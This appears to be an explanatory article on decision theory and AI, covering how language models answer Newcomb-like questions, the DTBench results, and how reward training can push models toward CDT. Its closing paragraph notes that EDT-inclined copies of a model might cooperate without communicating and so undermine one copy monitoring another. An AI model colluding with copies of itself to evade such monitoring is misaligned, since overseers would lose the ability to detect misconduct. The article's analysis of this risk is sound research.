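The wager can also fail if some agents tend to do the opposite of what this one does. Suppose that taking one container lowers the program's credence by 0.1 that each of M other programs does the same. The stakes for EDT become 1 + 0.1(N − M). If N and M are equal, only one tonne is at stake, as if the other programs did not exist. If M exceeds N by more than 10, even EDT recommends taking both. We can reasonably expect more similar agents than opposite ones, especially if people run many copies of the same software. But agents that reason similarly may have different goals. If some of the agents who choose as this one does would use the food to supply an invading army, their success counts against taking one container.

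### What language models answer

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions to measure how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Some test capability and have an agreed answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. Others test attitudes, such as what the model itself would recommend where CDT and EDT disagree. More capable models tended to favour EDT's answers.

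The question set, now called DTBench, contains 407 capability questions and another 130 about attitudes (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, while Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. On the attitude questions, a model's rates of agreement with EDT and CDT need not add up to 100%, because an answer can agree with both theories or with neither (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026).

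Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports the same link between capability and agreement with EDT. Letting each model use more computation on an answer raised both its capability and its agreement with EDT.

But the models may actually favour FDT, which usually agrees with EDT on these questions. The researchers found 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the option they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's option in 10. On one question, a version of XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 identified the problem, noted that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing to pay, and named refusal as the expected answer.

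Informal tests suggest the same. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all the leading models it tested would take one box. A follow-up with models from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, added the smoking lesion, and the models chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT with the tickle defence. The 2025 article warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. It also reports pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

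*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies models' choices rather than their opinions, and finds that telling models how similar another player is to them can lead them to cooperate. One of its similarity measures is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. But a high match rate does not by itself give an evidentialist a reason to cooperate. Two models that independently cooperate 10% of the time will make the same choice in 82% of games, even though neither's choice is evidence about the other's.

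The link between capability and EDT also does not show that EDT is correct, and these tests are better evidence of how models may behave than of how they should. Language models learn from human writing, including many online discussions in which people favour one-boxing, whereas most decision theorists favour two-boxing. Mythos 5's answer about blackmail shows how directly models can draw on such writing.

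### What training rewards

Other researchers study agents that learn from rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Over 1,000 simulated rounds, the paper's agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above Lewis's threshold, here 0.55, and both boxes when it was lower. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it did not have to learn from experience that one-boxing earns more.

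Agents that do learn from experience may well learn the opposite. Bell and colleagues studied a common kind of learner that estimates the value of each act from past rewards. They proved that if it settles on a policy in a Newcomb-like problem, that policy must be ratifiable, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. The predictor responds to the learner's general tendencies, so whatever those are, the learner does slightly better in rounds where it happens to take both. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that other learning methods lead to behaviour more like EDT's.

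Training can push language models towards CDT for a similar reason. Suppose that a model plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself 16 times over, and that the training method scores each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. Mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, the scores are:

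Cooperating: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47

Defecting: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

The average score is 0.75. Training that reinforces above-average attempts makes defection more common, even though a model that always defects scores zero.

In 2026, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 in this way, without giving it any new argument for CDT. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and only 2 switched the other way. Developers are unlikely to train their products on a game quite like this one, and the effect may be much weaker in ordinary training.

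A developer might even welcome such a change. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate better with one another without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy of a model to monitor another. Copies that cooperate may get higher payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a developer that relies on one copy to report another's misconduct may prefer them to defect.
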